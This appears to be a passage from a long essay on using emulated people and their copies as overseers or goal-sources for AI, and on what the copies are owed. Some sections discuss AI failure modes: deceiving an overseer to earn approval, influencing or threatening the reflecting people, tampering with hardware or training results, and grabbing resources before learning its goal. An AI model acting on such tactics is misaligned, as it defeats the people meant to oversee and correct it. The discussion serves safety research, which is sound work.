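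The effect was weak or inconsistent for GPT-2, one of the models tested. The versions trained to match brain data also didn't always beat the original models, so some of their advantage over the controls may exist because fine-tuning made the controls worse. The tests covered language skill, not values. They show that matching brain data can affect what a model is good at, but nobody has shown that it makes a model's moral judgements more like a particular person's.

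Even a good match could be misleading, because the AI might predict the auditor's brain activity in one part of its network and make its decisions in another. With an emulation, engineers could test for this by changing the same internal state in the AI and a fork, for instance by suppressing whatever represents doubt about a file, and checking whether their decisions change in the same way.

### Language models that answer as particular people

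The nearest thing to an imitated overseer today is a digital twin, a language model that answers questions as a particular person would. Most twins are ordinary models with a long description of the person in the prompt. The largest interview study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys twice, two weeks apart. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used each person's answers to predict others it had not seen.

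| Method | Correct answers on a large social survey |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin given only age, gender and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. By that measure, the twin prompted with the interview and survey answers scores 92%, but always choosing the most common answer scores 75% without using any information about the person. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency a twin closes. The prompted twin closes about two-thirds of the gap, and the trained model closes almost four-fifths.

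The twins did worse at predicting behaviour with money at stake. In five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the twin with the most information had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people who repeated the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show what people say they value but not how they act on it when something is at stake. Longer interviews may not help much, since cutting 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy on the survey only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

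Tests on entirely new questions were more discouraging. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions each, had reported that twins matched people's answers 87% as well as the people matched their own when asked again. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then compared twins with people from the same group in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629, the twins scored 0.748. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and one given only facts such as age, income and party scored 0.746. The correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real answers averaged only 0.20.

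The twins' errors are also a problem for using a twin as an overseer. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more rational, better informed and more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their originals. A twin of a sceptical reviewer might therefore trust an AI's plan more than the reviewer would. Park and colleagues' results on individuality were more encouraging. Their best twins agreed with the person 73% of the time and with an anonymous version of the model 64% of the time. But a twin can look accurate while ignoring what makes the person different. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins that reproduced the effect of a question's wording on a whole group but gave almost no information about which people departed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same weakness in most of its attempts to predict personality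 from people's writing.

An imitator of an emulated person would learn from millions of that person's decisions, including decisions with something at stake, instead of a few hours of answers. The experiments with twins show how to test such an imitator, though not how well it would work. The tester chooses cases where the person disagrees with most people, or with an ordinary language model, and checks whose answer the imitator gives. An operator could keep making new cases of this kind and have fresh forks answer them. Forks from one snapshot would also agree with one another more often than people repeat their own answers when asked again two weeks later, so the test could detect smaller failures.

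### Alignment as uploading by imitation

Cole Wyeth, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that aligning an AI to a person amounts to uploading the person by imitation. A faster copy of someone's brain would be more capable than the original and would probably still care what happened to them. Wyeth has seen no other convincing way to make a more capable agent share a person's values, and suspects there may be none. People's values often refer to the people who hold them. Wyeth, for example, wants to spend thousands of years solving mathematical problems, and would not be satisfied if something else solved them. An AI that served such values well in every situation would need a model of the person so detailed that it would in effect be running a copy of them.

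Wyeth is sure that a typical copy would care at least a little about its original, but he thinks it only plausible that a perfectly aligned successor must be a copy. He allows that a truly selfless altruist might be an exception, because a copy of a like-minded friend could serve the altruist's values just as well.

Since nobody can yet scan a living brain in enough detail, Wyeth proposes training an AI to predict a person's actions using recordings from their brain. At first, the recordings would be made so soon before each action that prediction was easy. The gap would then grow, so that the AI had to reproduce more of the person's thinking. Wyeth would train this AI from scratch, because a large language model might already be more capable than the person and only pretend to be them.

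Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, gives a related warning that predicting a person is harder than being one, because a predictor has to work out how likely the person was to say each of many things, while the person only has to say one. Training might therefore produce something more capable than the person, with aims of its own. Wyeth replies that for a deterministic person the two tasks are equally hard, so training should favour a plain copy if prediction is easy enough. An existing emulation would make these conditions easier to arrange, because the operator could run it without noise and give its complete brain state to the AI.

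Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory and AI safety, doubts that imitation would hold up in unfamiliar situations. AI systems have long been unreliable outside their training, and Dai has heard of little progress on the problem. Wyeth thinks progress is rapid and the problem solvable. DAgger with forks would make imitation more reliable, but only in situations that the AI reaches in training or that someone thinks to stage. In other situations, the AI would have to recognise that the situation was new and ask for help. Engineers can have several versions of the AI decide separately and treat disagreement as a sign that a situation is new, but this fails when all the versions make the same mistake.

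Dai also objects that the argument depends on a contested view of ethics. People have vague feelings, conflicting wishes and half-formed moral ideas, and there may be a correct way to turn these into definite preferences. If there isn't, each person has to make up their own mind, and running a copy of them may be the only way to find out what they would decide. If there is, a designed AI could apply the correct method without being a copy of anyone, while a copy might lack the ability or interest to discover it. Wyeth leans towards the view that there is no correct method. Dai thinks it unwise to base a safety plan on either view, since philosophers are unlikely to settle the question in time.

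Wyeth answered that the plan aims to prevent extinction, and that some copies could work on the ethics later. This reply is reasonable if the copies only keep people safe in the meantime, but weaker if they gain great power first, because Dai worries that someone with the resources of whole galaxies might waste them or do terrible things with them. Choosing the first people for their skill at philosophy would reduce this risk but, as Dai points out, would also produce a group whose views are unlike most people's.

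### Another fallible person

Even a perfect imitation of a person might not be aligned in the sense most people want. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, argues that copies of people are not aligned because people are not aligned with one another. An aligned AI would want only what is good for the people it serves, and no human is that selfless. The essay notes that few autocrats have served their citizens well, and predicts that a copied person with superhuman abilities would do no better. Wyeth proposes copying many people, so that the copies would restrain the worst among them, as people do now. The essay argues that this would fail once some copies made themselves much more capable than the rest.

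The two sides partly disagree about what alignment means. Wyeth wants each AI to share one person's values and rejects the idea of a single set of human values. By that standard, a faithful imitation of a selfish person is aligned, but only with that person. An overseer has to meet a different standard because an overseer's decisions affect other people.

Like a reward model, a faithful imitator would copy the person's errors. The operator can remove some of these errors from the training data by recording only rested forks and leaving out decisions that other people or later tests found to be wrong. The imitator would still copy mistakes that rested forks make and nobody catches.

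Power is harder to deal with in this way. Recordings of an auditor at work don't show what the auditor would do in charge of a government, so an AI that imitated them well could still act unpredictably if given that job. Even an AI that did exactly what the auditor would have done might govern badly. An operator can avoid much of this risk by using the imitator only for work that forks have demonstrated and leaving other decisions to people.

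## An emulated person's reflection as the AI's goal

A designed AI could take as its goal whatever a person would conclude after thinking for a very long time, rather than copying what that person does now. An auditor who would govern badly today might govern much better after a century of study. Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

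Christiano (2012) defined the idea mathematically in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. As far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He advised against running an AI with this goal and hoped that a precise definition would make its flaws easier to see.

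Part of this goal's appeal is that the AI gains nothing by deceiving its overseer. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares two AIs whose owner sometimes calls their actions "friendly". One AI's goal is to hear the word, so it would benefit from tricking the owner into saying it. The other treats the word as evidence about something else it values, and a trick would only make that evidence less reliable. A commenter objected that training might not produce the second kind, because both fit the training examples equally well. Christiano's definition has the same limitation because it specifies only the goal, and engineers would still need a way to make an AI adopt it.

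### The parts of the definition

The definition starts with a person, called H. Because Christiano had no emulation to use, he defined H as the simplest system that matches high-resolution data from a real human. In principle, one could find H by trying every possible program, shortest first, until one reproduced the recorded brain activity. Nobody could finish this search, but the definition doesn't require running it, because the search only serves to specify one program.

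The emulated person, H, works at an ideal computer, T, which is a mathematical object, like a version of Python with unlimited memory and time. H can run any program on T, make copies of themselves, or bring in emulations of other people. H could also ruin the reflection by starting a program that never ends. A timer could stop every program after a million years, but H might eventually want to run longer ones, and Christiano accepted that no safeguard would be complete.

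In the simplest version, the person finally reports a value function, which the AI then maximises. Christiano's version has a single number between 0 and 1 as its output:

U = the number that H finally enters into T

An AI can be given the goal of raising U even though the definition already fixes this number, just as the definition of π fixes its millionth digit. Before choosing the number, the people inside the reflection can simulate the Earth and the AI on their unlimited computer, watch what the AI does, and enter a high number if it behaves well. The simulated AI runs the same program as the real one and makes the same choices. An AI that doesn't know U can therefore expect U to be higher if it behaves well in reality.

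Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay by Christiano, proposes that the person rate actions instead of whole possible worlds, according to how good they would judge each action to be after reflection. Actions are easier to rate. The person also only needs to be as wise as the AI, since consequences the AI can't foresee can't guide its choice.

The AI never has to compute these ratings exactly. Suppose it must decide whether to flood an inhabited valley for a reservoir. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the person would end up rating this at 0.9 and a 30% chance that they would rate it at 0.1. The expected rating is

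0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

If the AI is confident that the person would rate postponing the decision at 0.75, it postpones.

### What a working emulation replaces

Recovering a person from brain data is the hardest part of the definition to get right. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described several ways a search for the simplest program could go wrong. If the universe follows short deterministic laws, the best description of a person's behaviour may be a description of the whole universe, which doesn't isolate the person. An agent with far more computing power could also simulate the experiment that defines H, and perhaps control its result.

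With a working emulation, H is a file, so the definition no longer needs a search for a model of the person. People who knew the original can also talk to H and judge whether it is the same person, but that test covers only short periods. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for how synapses change might pass for the original for a week and become a different person over a century. Christiano has argued that a slightly wrong model of a person would soon make bad predictions, so observers could rule it out. This helps only when there are observations of the real person to compare with, and nobody has been observed reflecting for a hundred years.

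An operator can also run short versions of the reflection. A fork could spend a month, then a year, on the question of the valley while the AI predicts its conclusion. Comparing the predictions with the results would show how well the AI understands H and whether its accuracy falls over longer periods. At the forum post's prices, a year of one fork's time would cost $175 to $700 million, and a century would take 20 years even at the post's top speed. The AI could also try to predict what a biological person would conclude after a year of thinking about the valley on an ordinary salary, but nobody could repeat that year from the same starting point.

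### A century with an unlimited computer

When Christiano published the proposal, a commenter pointed out that someone locked in a box for life to answer a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill, and might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would not have to live in a box. With unlimited computing power, they would probably start by creating pleasant surroundings and a community of copies of themselves, other emulated people, or people reconstructed by simulating worlds like the Earth.

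These remedies cause other problems. Simulating a world like the Earth means simulating its wars and famines, which a moral person might refuse to do. Someone who can have any company and any pleasure may also put off the question forever. Another commenter argued that one person could not build and govern a society while keeping their values from drifting. An operator with several emulated people could avoid some of this by starting with a team and a finished environment. Short runs would show whether the team kept working, though a team that works well for a year could still stop working well in its thirtieth year.

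The person's values may change simply because they realise where they are. Christiano conceded that if he found himself in a clearly hypothetical situation, his views on how much hypothetical people matter would change. If the reflecting people decided that everyone should look after themselves, they might define a goal that served them and ignored the biological humans outside. A fork running on a real computer has the same conflict of interest, even though it is not hypothetical, because it may care more about other forks than about people it will never meet again.

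One way to limit drift is to restart the person every day. In QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), the AI first sends its user a file of random text. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back an answer, and the AI then starts to pursue a goal. That goal depends on what the user would have answered if the file had contained something else, such as a moral question and notes from an earlier imagined day. The chain of imagined days can be as long as it takes to answer the question. Leake and Persson worked out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

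With an emulation, an operator could run such a chain instead of imagining it. Each morning, a fork would start from the same snapshot, read the notes, work for a day and add to them. No fork would be lonely for longer than a day, and each would read the accumulated conclusions with the person's original values. But the fork on day 10,000 would spend much of its time catching up, as the players in the programming relay did. The notes could also mislead later forks. If a fork wrote down a persuasive but bad argument on day 200, each later fork would read it for the first time, with no memory of having doubted it.

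### Whether the AI could predict the answer

Wei Dai's objection to Christiano's proposal uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a file but nobody can feasibly turn back into it. Suppose the AI receives only the hash of the brain data, and the definition of H begins by searching for the data that produce that hash. The definition still picks out the same person, and we would be confident that this person condemns torture, but the AI could not work that out from the definition. Dai thought raw brain data might be almost as useless to an AI with a realistic amount of computing power.

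Christiano answered that the AI could notice how well people predict one another, and borrow their methods or ask them. Dai doubted that the AI could borrow those methods without already having a usable model of a human. He also wondered what the AI could ask and how anyone could answer, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally.

A working emulation removes most of this difficulty, because the AI can run a fork for an hour and ask it about torture. Even without an emulation, the objection is weaker than it was in 2012, since language models can already predict what people think of torture. But some of the most important questions have no obvious answer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay about whether people's moral views will converge, gives the example of digital minds designed to enjoy servitude. An AI could predict a fork's first reaction to such minds and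 still be unable to predict what the fork would think of them after a century.

Christiano later changed the definition, partly because he wasn't sure a powerful AI could reason about something so abstract. He also worried that hypothetical people in strange circumstances might reach different conclusions from ours. The newer version relies on the AI's predictions of what people living in the real world under its protection would want for their own future. Christiano described a weakness in this version. People in a possible future may notice that their AI made a bad mistake early on, but say they are satisfied because undoing the mistake would mean they never existed.

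### Acting before the answer is known

An AI that doesn't yet know its goal has reason to find out. In the reservoir example, knowing the person's final view would let the AI flood the valley if the rating was 0.9 and postpone if it was 0.1. Its expected rating would then be

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.855

compared with 0.75 for postponing without knowing. The AI would therefore accept any cost below 0.105 to learn the answer. If it didn't realise that the person cared about the valley's inhabitants, it might count the cost of covering their homes with computers as zero. Commenters on Christiano's proposal feared that an AI might use up the whole world in this way before it learned what the world was for.

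One commenter replied that an AI clever enough to see that it needs control of the world would probably also see that it should take control without destroying anything. This seems right if the AI understands people at least roughly. The same commenter was more worried that an AI with realistic computing power would achieve nothing. Others answered that the definition might be so complicated that the AI would never finish working it out, and so would keep gathering resources forever.

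An emulation can give the AI rough answers quickly. Engineers could require the AI to consult a fork before any irreversible step, and the fork could tell it within minutes that people's homes matter. But engineers could just as well require the AI to ask a biological person, who would give the same answer for much less money.

### Influence from the AI

If the people inside the reflection simulate the AI to see how it behaves, they also give it a chance to influence them. The simulated AI could argue for a goal that is easy to satisfy, or threaten to behave badly unless it gets one. A commenter thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

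The simplest defence is for the reflecting people not to run the AI or take any other input from outside until they understand the danger well enough to decide for themselves whether to look. This doesn't fit well with Christiano's single number, because the people choosing it can reward good behaviour only if they know what the AI does. It fits better with the version in which they report a value function.

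If the reflection runs on real hardware, the AI might tamper with the computer. Tampering is pointless if the AI's goal is what H would output, just as misprinting a digit of π doesn't change π. But if engineers train the AI on results from actual runs, it could gain by corrupting those results. The engineers should therefore save H's snapshot before they build the AI, just as QACI's user gives an answer before the AI begins to pursue a goal. They could also publish a hash of the snapshot so that anyone could later check that the file hadn't changed.

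### Testing whether forks converge

Early choices may determine what a person concludes after reflecting. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, regularly turns its readers into egoists. Someone who reads it early may interpret everything else differently. Even the weather or a person's breakfast could affect how they choose to reflect. If so, "what this person would conclude" has no single answer, and an AI can't take it as a goal without further instructions.

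An operator could measure this with an emulation by saving a snapshot, starting a hundred forks from it, and giving each a slightly different first day. All the forks would then reflect under the same conditions and regularly answer the same questions with scores from 0 to 100.

The forks should have no contact with one another. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), language models that changed their verdict during a debate sometimes adopted values that only their opponent had mentioned at first. The original person should also answer the questions before the scan, because answers can be stable and still differ from what the experimenters intended. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) tested language models playing characters with assigned values in repeated conversations. When GPT-4o played them, only 1.9% of the characters drifted from the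 values they showed in their first two conversations. Yet across the models tested, characters assigned a balanced position between survival and self-expression often came out more concerned with survival.

How long such a test must last depends on its design. Suppose a fork's score on some question takes a random step each year with a standard deviation of 3 points. If nothing pulls the forks together, their scores spread out as the square root of time. If reflection pulls them toward a common conclusion c, the score might follow

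next score = score + 0.1 × (c − score) + random step

The table compares the two cases, ignoring the limits of the scale. In the "spread" columns, all forks start at c, and the spread is the standard deviation of their scores. In the "gap" columns, two groups of forks start with average scores 20 points apart.

| Years | Spread, no pull | Spread, with pull | Gap, no pull | Gap, with pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
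| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 20 | 18 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 20 | 13 |
| 25 | 15.0 | 6.9 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 30.0 | 6.9 | 20 | 0 |

A hundred forks that start with the same view would reveal almost nothing in the first few years. Forethought makes the same point with people who set off from one spot, whose closeness after ten metres is little evidence of where they will be after a hundred miles. Two groups that start with different views would reveal much more. With fifty forks in each, random variation would add only about 0.6 points of noise to the gap between them after one year, so a fall from 20 points to 18 would be detectable. Either test would cost about $1.8 billion a year on the middle estimate of computing costs.

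The operator could create the gap by having one group read the egoist novel first and the other the best arguments for altruism. But views that people adopt under persuasion often fade. The AI's effect on political opinions, for example, faded within months. A closing gap might therefore show only that the forks had forgotten what they read first. To check, the operator should later have each group read what the other began with. If the order still affects their conclusions once everyone has read everything, the result depends on the path.

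### Agreement between forks

Agreement among the forks would show that the small differences the operator introduced don't matter for this person, but not that the conclusion is right, or even that reflection produced it. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions in 54 experiments. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, but they were already in the first version. Forks of one person would probably agree on many things because they started with the same views, so the operator should give most weight to questions on which the forks initially disagreed or changed their minds.

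The way the forks reflect could also lead them all to the same view. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that started with different beliefs moved toward similar ones during long conversations with themselves, which suggests that the conversations caused the shift. Years of solitary thought might do something similar to people. To test this, the operator could put forks of a second person with very different values through the same routine. The operator could also give some forks of the first person ordinary jobs and company while they reflect. If everyone who reflects alone ends up with the same view and nobody else does, the solitude probably caused it.

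Asking the forks whether their reflection went well is a weak check. As Carlsmith notes, a person brainwashed into fanaticism can sincerely endorse the brainwashing. He also considers the possibility that every version of a person who learns enough would adopt the same idea, even though it is wrong in some sense. Fresh forks, which still have the original values, could judge the arguments but might not understand them. Carlsmith imagines a hugely enhanced version of himself who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and who can't explain why this is better than a world of happy puppies. A fresh fork would choose the puppies, and there may be no fact about whether the fork or the enhanced version is mistaken.

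### Disagreement between forks

If sixty forks end up in favour of flooding the valley and forty against, the operator has learned that this person's reflection doesn't settle the question. The forks may still all have reasoned well. According to *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), several ways of balancing one's principles and judgements may be equally coherent. Christiano also points out, in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, that a person has conflicting desires and that different kinds of reflection could favour different ones.

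Frequent changes of mind during reflection are weaker evidence that something has gone wrong. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked three models as they worked through moral problems in four steps. The models kept to one ethical framework throughout in only 16 to 18% of the 3,596 attempts. GPT-5 was 6.7 percentage points more accurate when it stayed with one framework, but Llama 3.3 was 2.2 points less accurate.

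Disagreement could also appear late. Forethought expects people to agree on goods such as health, which are useful for almost any purpose, and to disagree once technology lets them pursue their final aims more exactly. Even two people who want as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are the happiest and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Forks of one person have more in common than two strangers do, so they might agree for longer. A test limited to questions about reservoirs and hospitals would miss such differences.

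An AI could still act on whatever nearly all the forks agree on. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or making helium, so their agreement could rule out many bad goals even if they never agreed on the best one. Where the forks disagree, the operator could average their scores or let them negotiate, but choosing between those rules is itself a value judgement, and the forks may disagree about that too.

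Christiano's comment suggests that the person take small steps and approve each one before taking the next. The first steps would remove dangers such as war and extinction, which leave people little time to think. He expects the method to become less useful once the most urgent problems are solved, because people would then have to decide which kind of reflection is best. With an emulation, an operator could let a fork reflect for a month and ask a fresh fork whether to continue from there or go back to the snapshot. A biological person with an AI adviser can take the same small steps, but can't undo a month that changed them for the worse.

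## What the copies are owed

An operator who restores the snapshot after a bad month also ends the fork who lived through that month. Using forks to judge a million cases, as described earlier, ends a million forks after half an hour each. If forks are people, or may be, this could limit how far anyone should use these methods, however well they work.

### Whether a fork's interests count

The median expert in *Futures with Digital Minds* gave a 90% probability that computers could in principle have experiences, and the most common answer was 100%. An emulation is more likely than most software to have experiences because it reproduces the workings of a brain that had them.

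The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that the moral problem doesn't depend on being certain that emulations are conscious. They think it reasonable to give at least a 50% probability that an emulation is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than 1% to its interests mattering about as much as a human's. Even 1% is a far higher risk than we let airlines impose on passengers. If there is a 1% chance that ending a copy is as bad as killing someone, ending a million copies is as bad, on average, as 10,000 deaths. But the copies are so alike that either all of them matter this much or none do, so the operator is taking a 1% chance of doing something as bad as causing a million deaths.

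*3. Uploading* proposes that all copies of a person share one vote and one unit of moral worth. Sharing a vote makes sense, since otherwise anyone could win an election by copying themselves. Sharing moral worth is much less plausible when the copies are in pain, because a thousand of them would count for no more than one person, and an operator could reduce what each copy was owed by starting more.

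### Death or a forgotten half hour

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy in which emulated workers do most jobs. Most of them are temporary copies who end after a short task. Hanson expects them to see ending as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as death. He compares it to going to a party after taking a drug that will erase all memory of it.

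Derek Parfit's work on personal identity gives this view some support. As *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) explains, strict identity allows a person only one successor, so it cannot hold if someone splits into two people who remember the same life. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival, which might make death less frightening. Michael Cerullo, quoted in Inverse, instead allows identity to branch, so every copy continues the original.

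Both views can reassure a person who is about to save a snapshot, because somebody will carry on from that moment. They are less reassuring to a fork that has been running for half an hour, because the other forks share its childhood but will never remember that half hour.

Commenters on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, made related objections. One pointed out that someone who took the drug halfway through a sentence would have to finish the sentence when it wore off. The drug would have to keep an untouched copy of the brain's state throughout the party, so the example assumes the copying it is supposed to make familiar. The same commenter noted that evolution could produce copies who were willing to die, as honeybees are, but who still saw it as death. Another asked who the "I" is that chooses to forget. A fork that can do demanding work is a whole person who can think about its own life,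 and the commenter saw no reason why it would choose to stop.

Anders Sandberg, who studies the ethics of emulation, takes a position in between. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and it irreversibly ends experience and identity. An emulation restored from a backup loses only its memories since the backup, which Sandberg calls a partial death. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), imagines an AI person named Shriya who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a five-month-old backup. Her loss resembles amnesia, but it would be much more like death if her last backup dated from when she was five years old.

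If death is a matter of degree, how bad it is to end a fork depends heavily on how long it has lived. Ending one after half an hour may be little worse than forgetting half an hour. After thirty years of reflection, no backup contains anyone like the person who would be lost, so even someone who accepts Hanson's view should regard deletion as close to an ordinary death.

The comparison with forgetting also requires that someone goes on living. If the scan destroyed the original brain and the operator runs the emulation only for half-hour tasks, no one lives on who has merely forgotten something. An operator who relies on this comparison should keep at least one copy running with a life of its own.

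### Consent before the snapshot

Every fork remembers agreeing to the work, but it is unclear how far that agreement binds it. Schwitzgebel discusses the reverse case, in which Shriya is restored from a backup made before she promised to give lectures, so she can't remember promising. Perhaps she should give them if the backup is five months old, but not if it is five years old. By similar reasoning, the agreement should bind a fork less as the fork changes, but should still bind it almost fully after half an hour.

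However, agreeing to be ended differs from agreeing to give lectures. Volunteers in medical research can withdraw at any time, and few people would hold someone to a promise to die. If ending a fork may kill someone, the fork's present wish should override what it agreed to before the snapshot.

Asking in advance can't rule out refusals. If 300 test forks all agree to deletion, the operator can be 95% confident that the refusal rate is below about 1%, but a rate just under that could still mean up to 10,000 refusals among a million forks. An operator could also try different wordings on fresh forks until one reliably won consent. It would be safer for an independent person to ask, in words the operator can't change.

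There is a similar worry about who volunteers. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), expected employers to copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" and asked why they wouldn't also use threats or pain. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan later added that humans would at first control whose brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. Hanson could find no good reason to expect universal slavery, and argues in the book that low wages would leave little profit in owning slaves. There is also a practical reason not to select overseers for docility, since someone who can't refuse an operator is unlikely to stand up to a persuasive AI.

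### Emma

Bradley and Saad build their argument around Emma, a fictional emulation in the year 2080. A company called OpenMind combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers and adjusts the result by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, Emma's mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. Once she can think coherently, the company tests whether she is safe. It makes her believe she has escaped into the real world and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. If she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again.

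OpenMind also finds that Emma does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday, so it puts her in that state. For research, it lets her divide problems among copies who exist only long enough to solve their part.

Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which this treatment plausibly wrongs Emma, and OpenMind would have to avoid or justify all of them. OpenMind deceives her because an emulation that recognised a test could behave well until its release. Deleting her belief that humans should not dominate AI systems is brainwashing. Confining her to a secure laboratory is like imprisoning an innocent person, which is wrong even if the prison is pleasant. Destroying her copies is hard to justify as self-defence, since most pose no immediate threat and OpenMind created whatever danger there is. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption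 against creating and aligning such beings, but they don't claim that it can't be done ethically.

One reply is that Emma's life could contain enough pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad answer with Schwitzgebel's example that he can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise. A later copy's happiness also can't compensate an earlier copy who suffered. OpenMind might also say that a less ethical rival would treat emulations worse, but if every company reasoned this way, they would create the race they feared.

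Some of the objections do not apply to the emulated overseer, because it judges other systems, whereas Emma is the one OpenMind is trying to align. An operator can choose an overseer whose values people already trust, so there is less reason to reshape those values. The biological original can also consent before the scan, but Emma could not consent to the process that gave her the ability to consent. Other objections remain, because some trials still involve deception, security still requires confinement, and most of the methods still end forks. Early attempts to emulate the overseer might also produce confused or suffering minds before anyone had a working emulation to ask.

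Replacing forks with AI judges may not avoid the problem. Bradley and Saad extend their argument to successors of language models that show plausible signs of consciousness.

### Archives and merged memories

An operator could archive forks instead of deleting them. An archived fork experiences nothing, but somebody could restart it. Bradley and Saad object that backups multiply the beings someone has wrongly created, and they ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys the backups. An archive can also be stolen, and Hanson expects most emulations to fear theft of their minds because it could lead to torture and slavery.

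Another option is retirement. The blog Computational Complexity (2016) describes Hanson's version, in which a copy works for as little as a few minutes and then has a long retirement at a slow speed.

Merging the fork's memories into a continuing copy would largely settle the dispute, because that copy would remember the half hour. *3. Uploading* considers it almost certain that copies can merge if they have lived apart for only minutes, or perhaps even months. Hanson assumes that people will still understand brains too poorly to reorganise emulations beyond a limited set of tweaks, and a commenter on his blog thinks merging would be beyond the science of that period.

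The doubts seem justified. The simplest method would be to add up what each fork learned:

merged brain = snapshot + changes in fork 1 + changes in fork 2 + …

Adding every fork's brain changes to the continuing copy works only if the changes don't interfere with one another, and different memories probably involve many of the same synapses. A thousand forks who read the same instructions would also have undergone similar changes, and adding those a thousand times could badly distort the brain. Averaging the changes would avoid this but would shrink anything only one fork learned to a thousandth of its strength. For now, a realistic substitute is for each fork to write the continuing copy a letter.

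### A strict rule

Suppose an institution never deceives a fork or makes it suffer, and deletes a fork only if the fork consents after finishing its work. Forks who refuse deletion can choose to be archived or to keep running.

Forks can still judge most cases if the operator explains the arrangement before saving the snapshot, records each verdict, and only then asks the fork whether it agrees to end. Distressing cases have to be judged some other way. One emulated person could judge all million cases in sequence, which would avoid ending anyone, but that would take 250 working years, or 50 calendar years at the top speed given in the forum post, and the judge would no longer come to each case fresh.

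Dividing a hard question among copies remains acceptable for the same reasons. A copy may see only 64 lines of a program, but it isn't being deceived if it knows it is working on part of a larger task. If it stops halfway, another copy can take over its question.

Recording is acceptable if forks know that the operator is reading their brain activity, which Emma did not know. The test with planted errors can go ahead as long as every reader knows that some reports contain them. But the operator can't cause strong regret or distress just to teach a decoder to recognise it, so the decoder will have fewer examples of the reactions that may matter most. If a fork agrees to be deleted and a recording is complete enough to restart it, the operator should erase the recording too.

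The obligations to copies restrict repeated trials more. The operator can't lie to a fork about who wrote a plan, and tiring a fork out for ten hours probably breaks the rule against suffering. A fork that spends three months in a simulated world has to know that the world is simulated. The operator can still test the effects of order, praise and missing information if forks know that others may be reading different versions.

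Forks who know about the trials may be more careful than usual. The operator can reduce this problem by telling every fork, including those making real decisions, that its case may be a trial, so that they all judge in the same frame of mind. Hanson expects emulations to agree to simulations that they can't tell from reality at the time, and thinks that suspecting they are in one would make them especially loyal and reliable. However, Bradley and Saad include leaving Emma unsure whether she is in training in their discussion of deception, so a stricter reading of the rule might forbid this too.

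The rule affects long reflection most. To test whether forks converge, the operator keeps them apart for years, which could make them lonely, and they must be free to stop. If 5% of the remaining forks leave each year, about 28 of 100 are left after 25 years. Those may be the ones who like solitude, so their agreement would be weaker evidence about what the person would conclude. A chain of daily restarts avoids long isolation but produces 10,000 forks in 10,000 days, each of whom may refuse deletion.

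The rule still permits shorter periods of reflection, with company and regular chances to leave. Christiano's original definition is also compatible with the rule, because nobody has to run the reflection that the definition describes. But if an AI predicted the result by simulating the person in enough detail, it might create the beings that the rule protects.

### The cost of keeping every fork

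AI Impacts estimates that a human brain stores 10 to 100 terabytes, while Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reports an estimate of about 1,000 terabytes. A saved emulation could be larger, since Zanichelli and colleagues expect a moderately detailed one to need a computing cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus.

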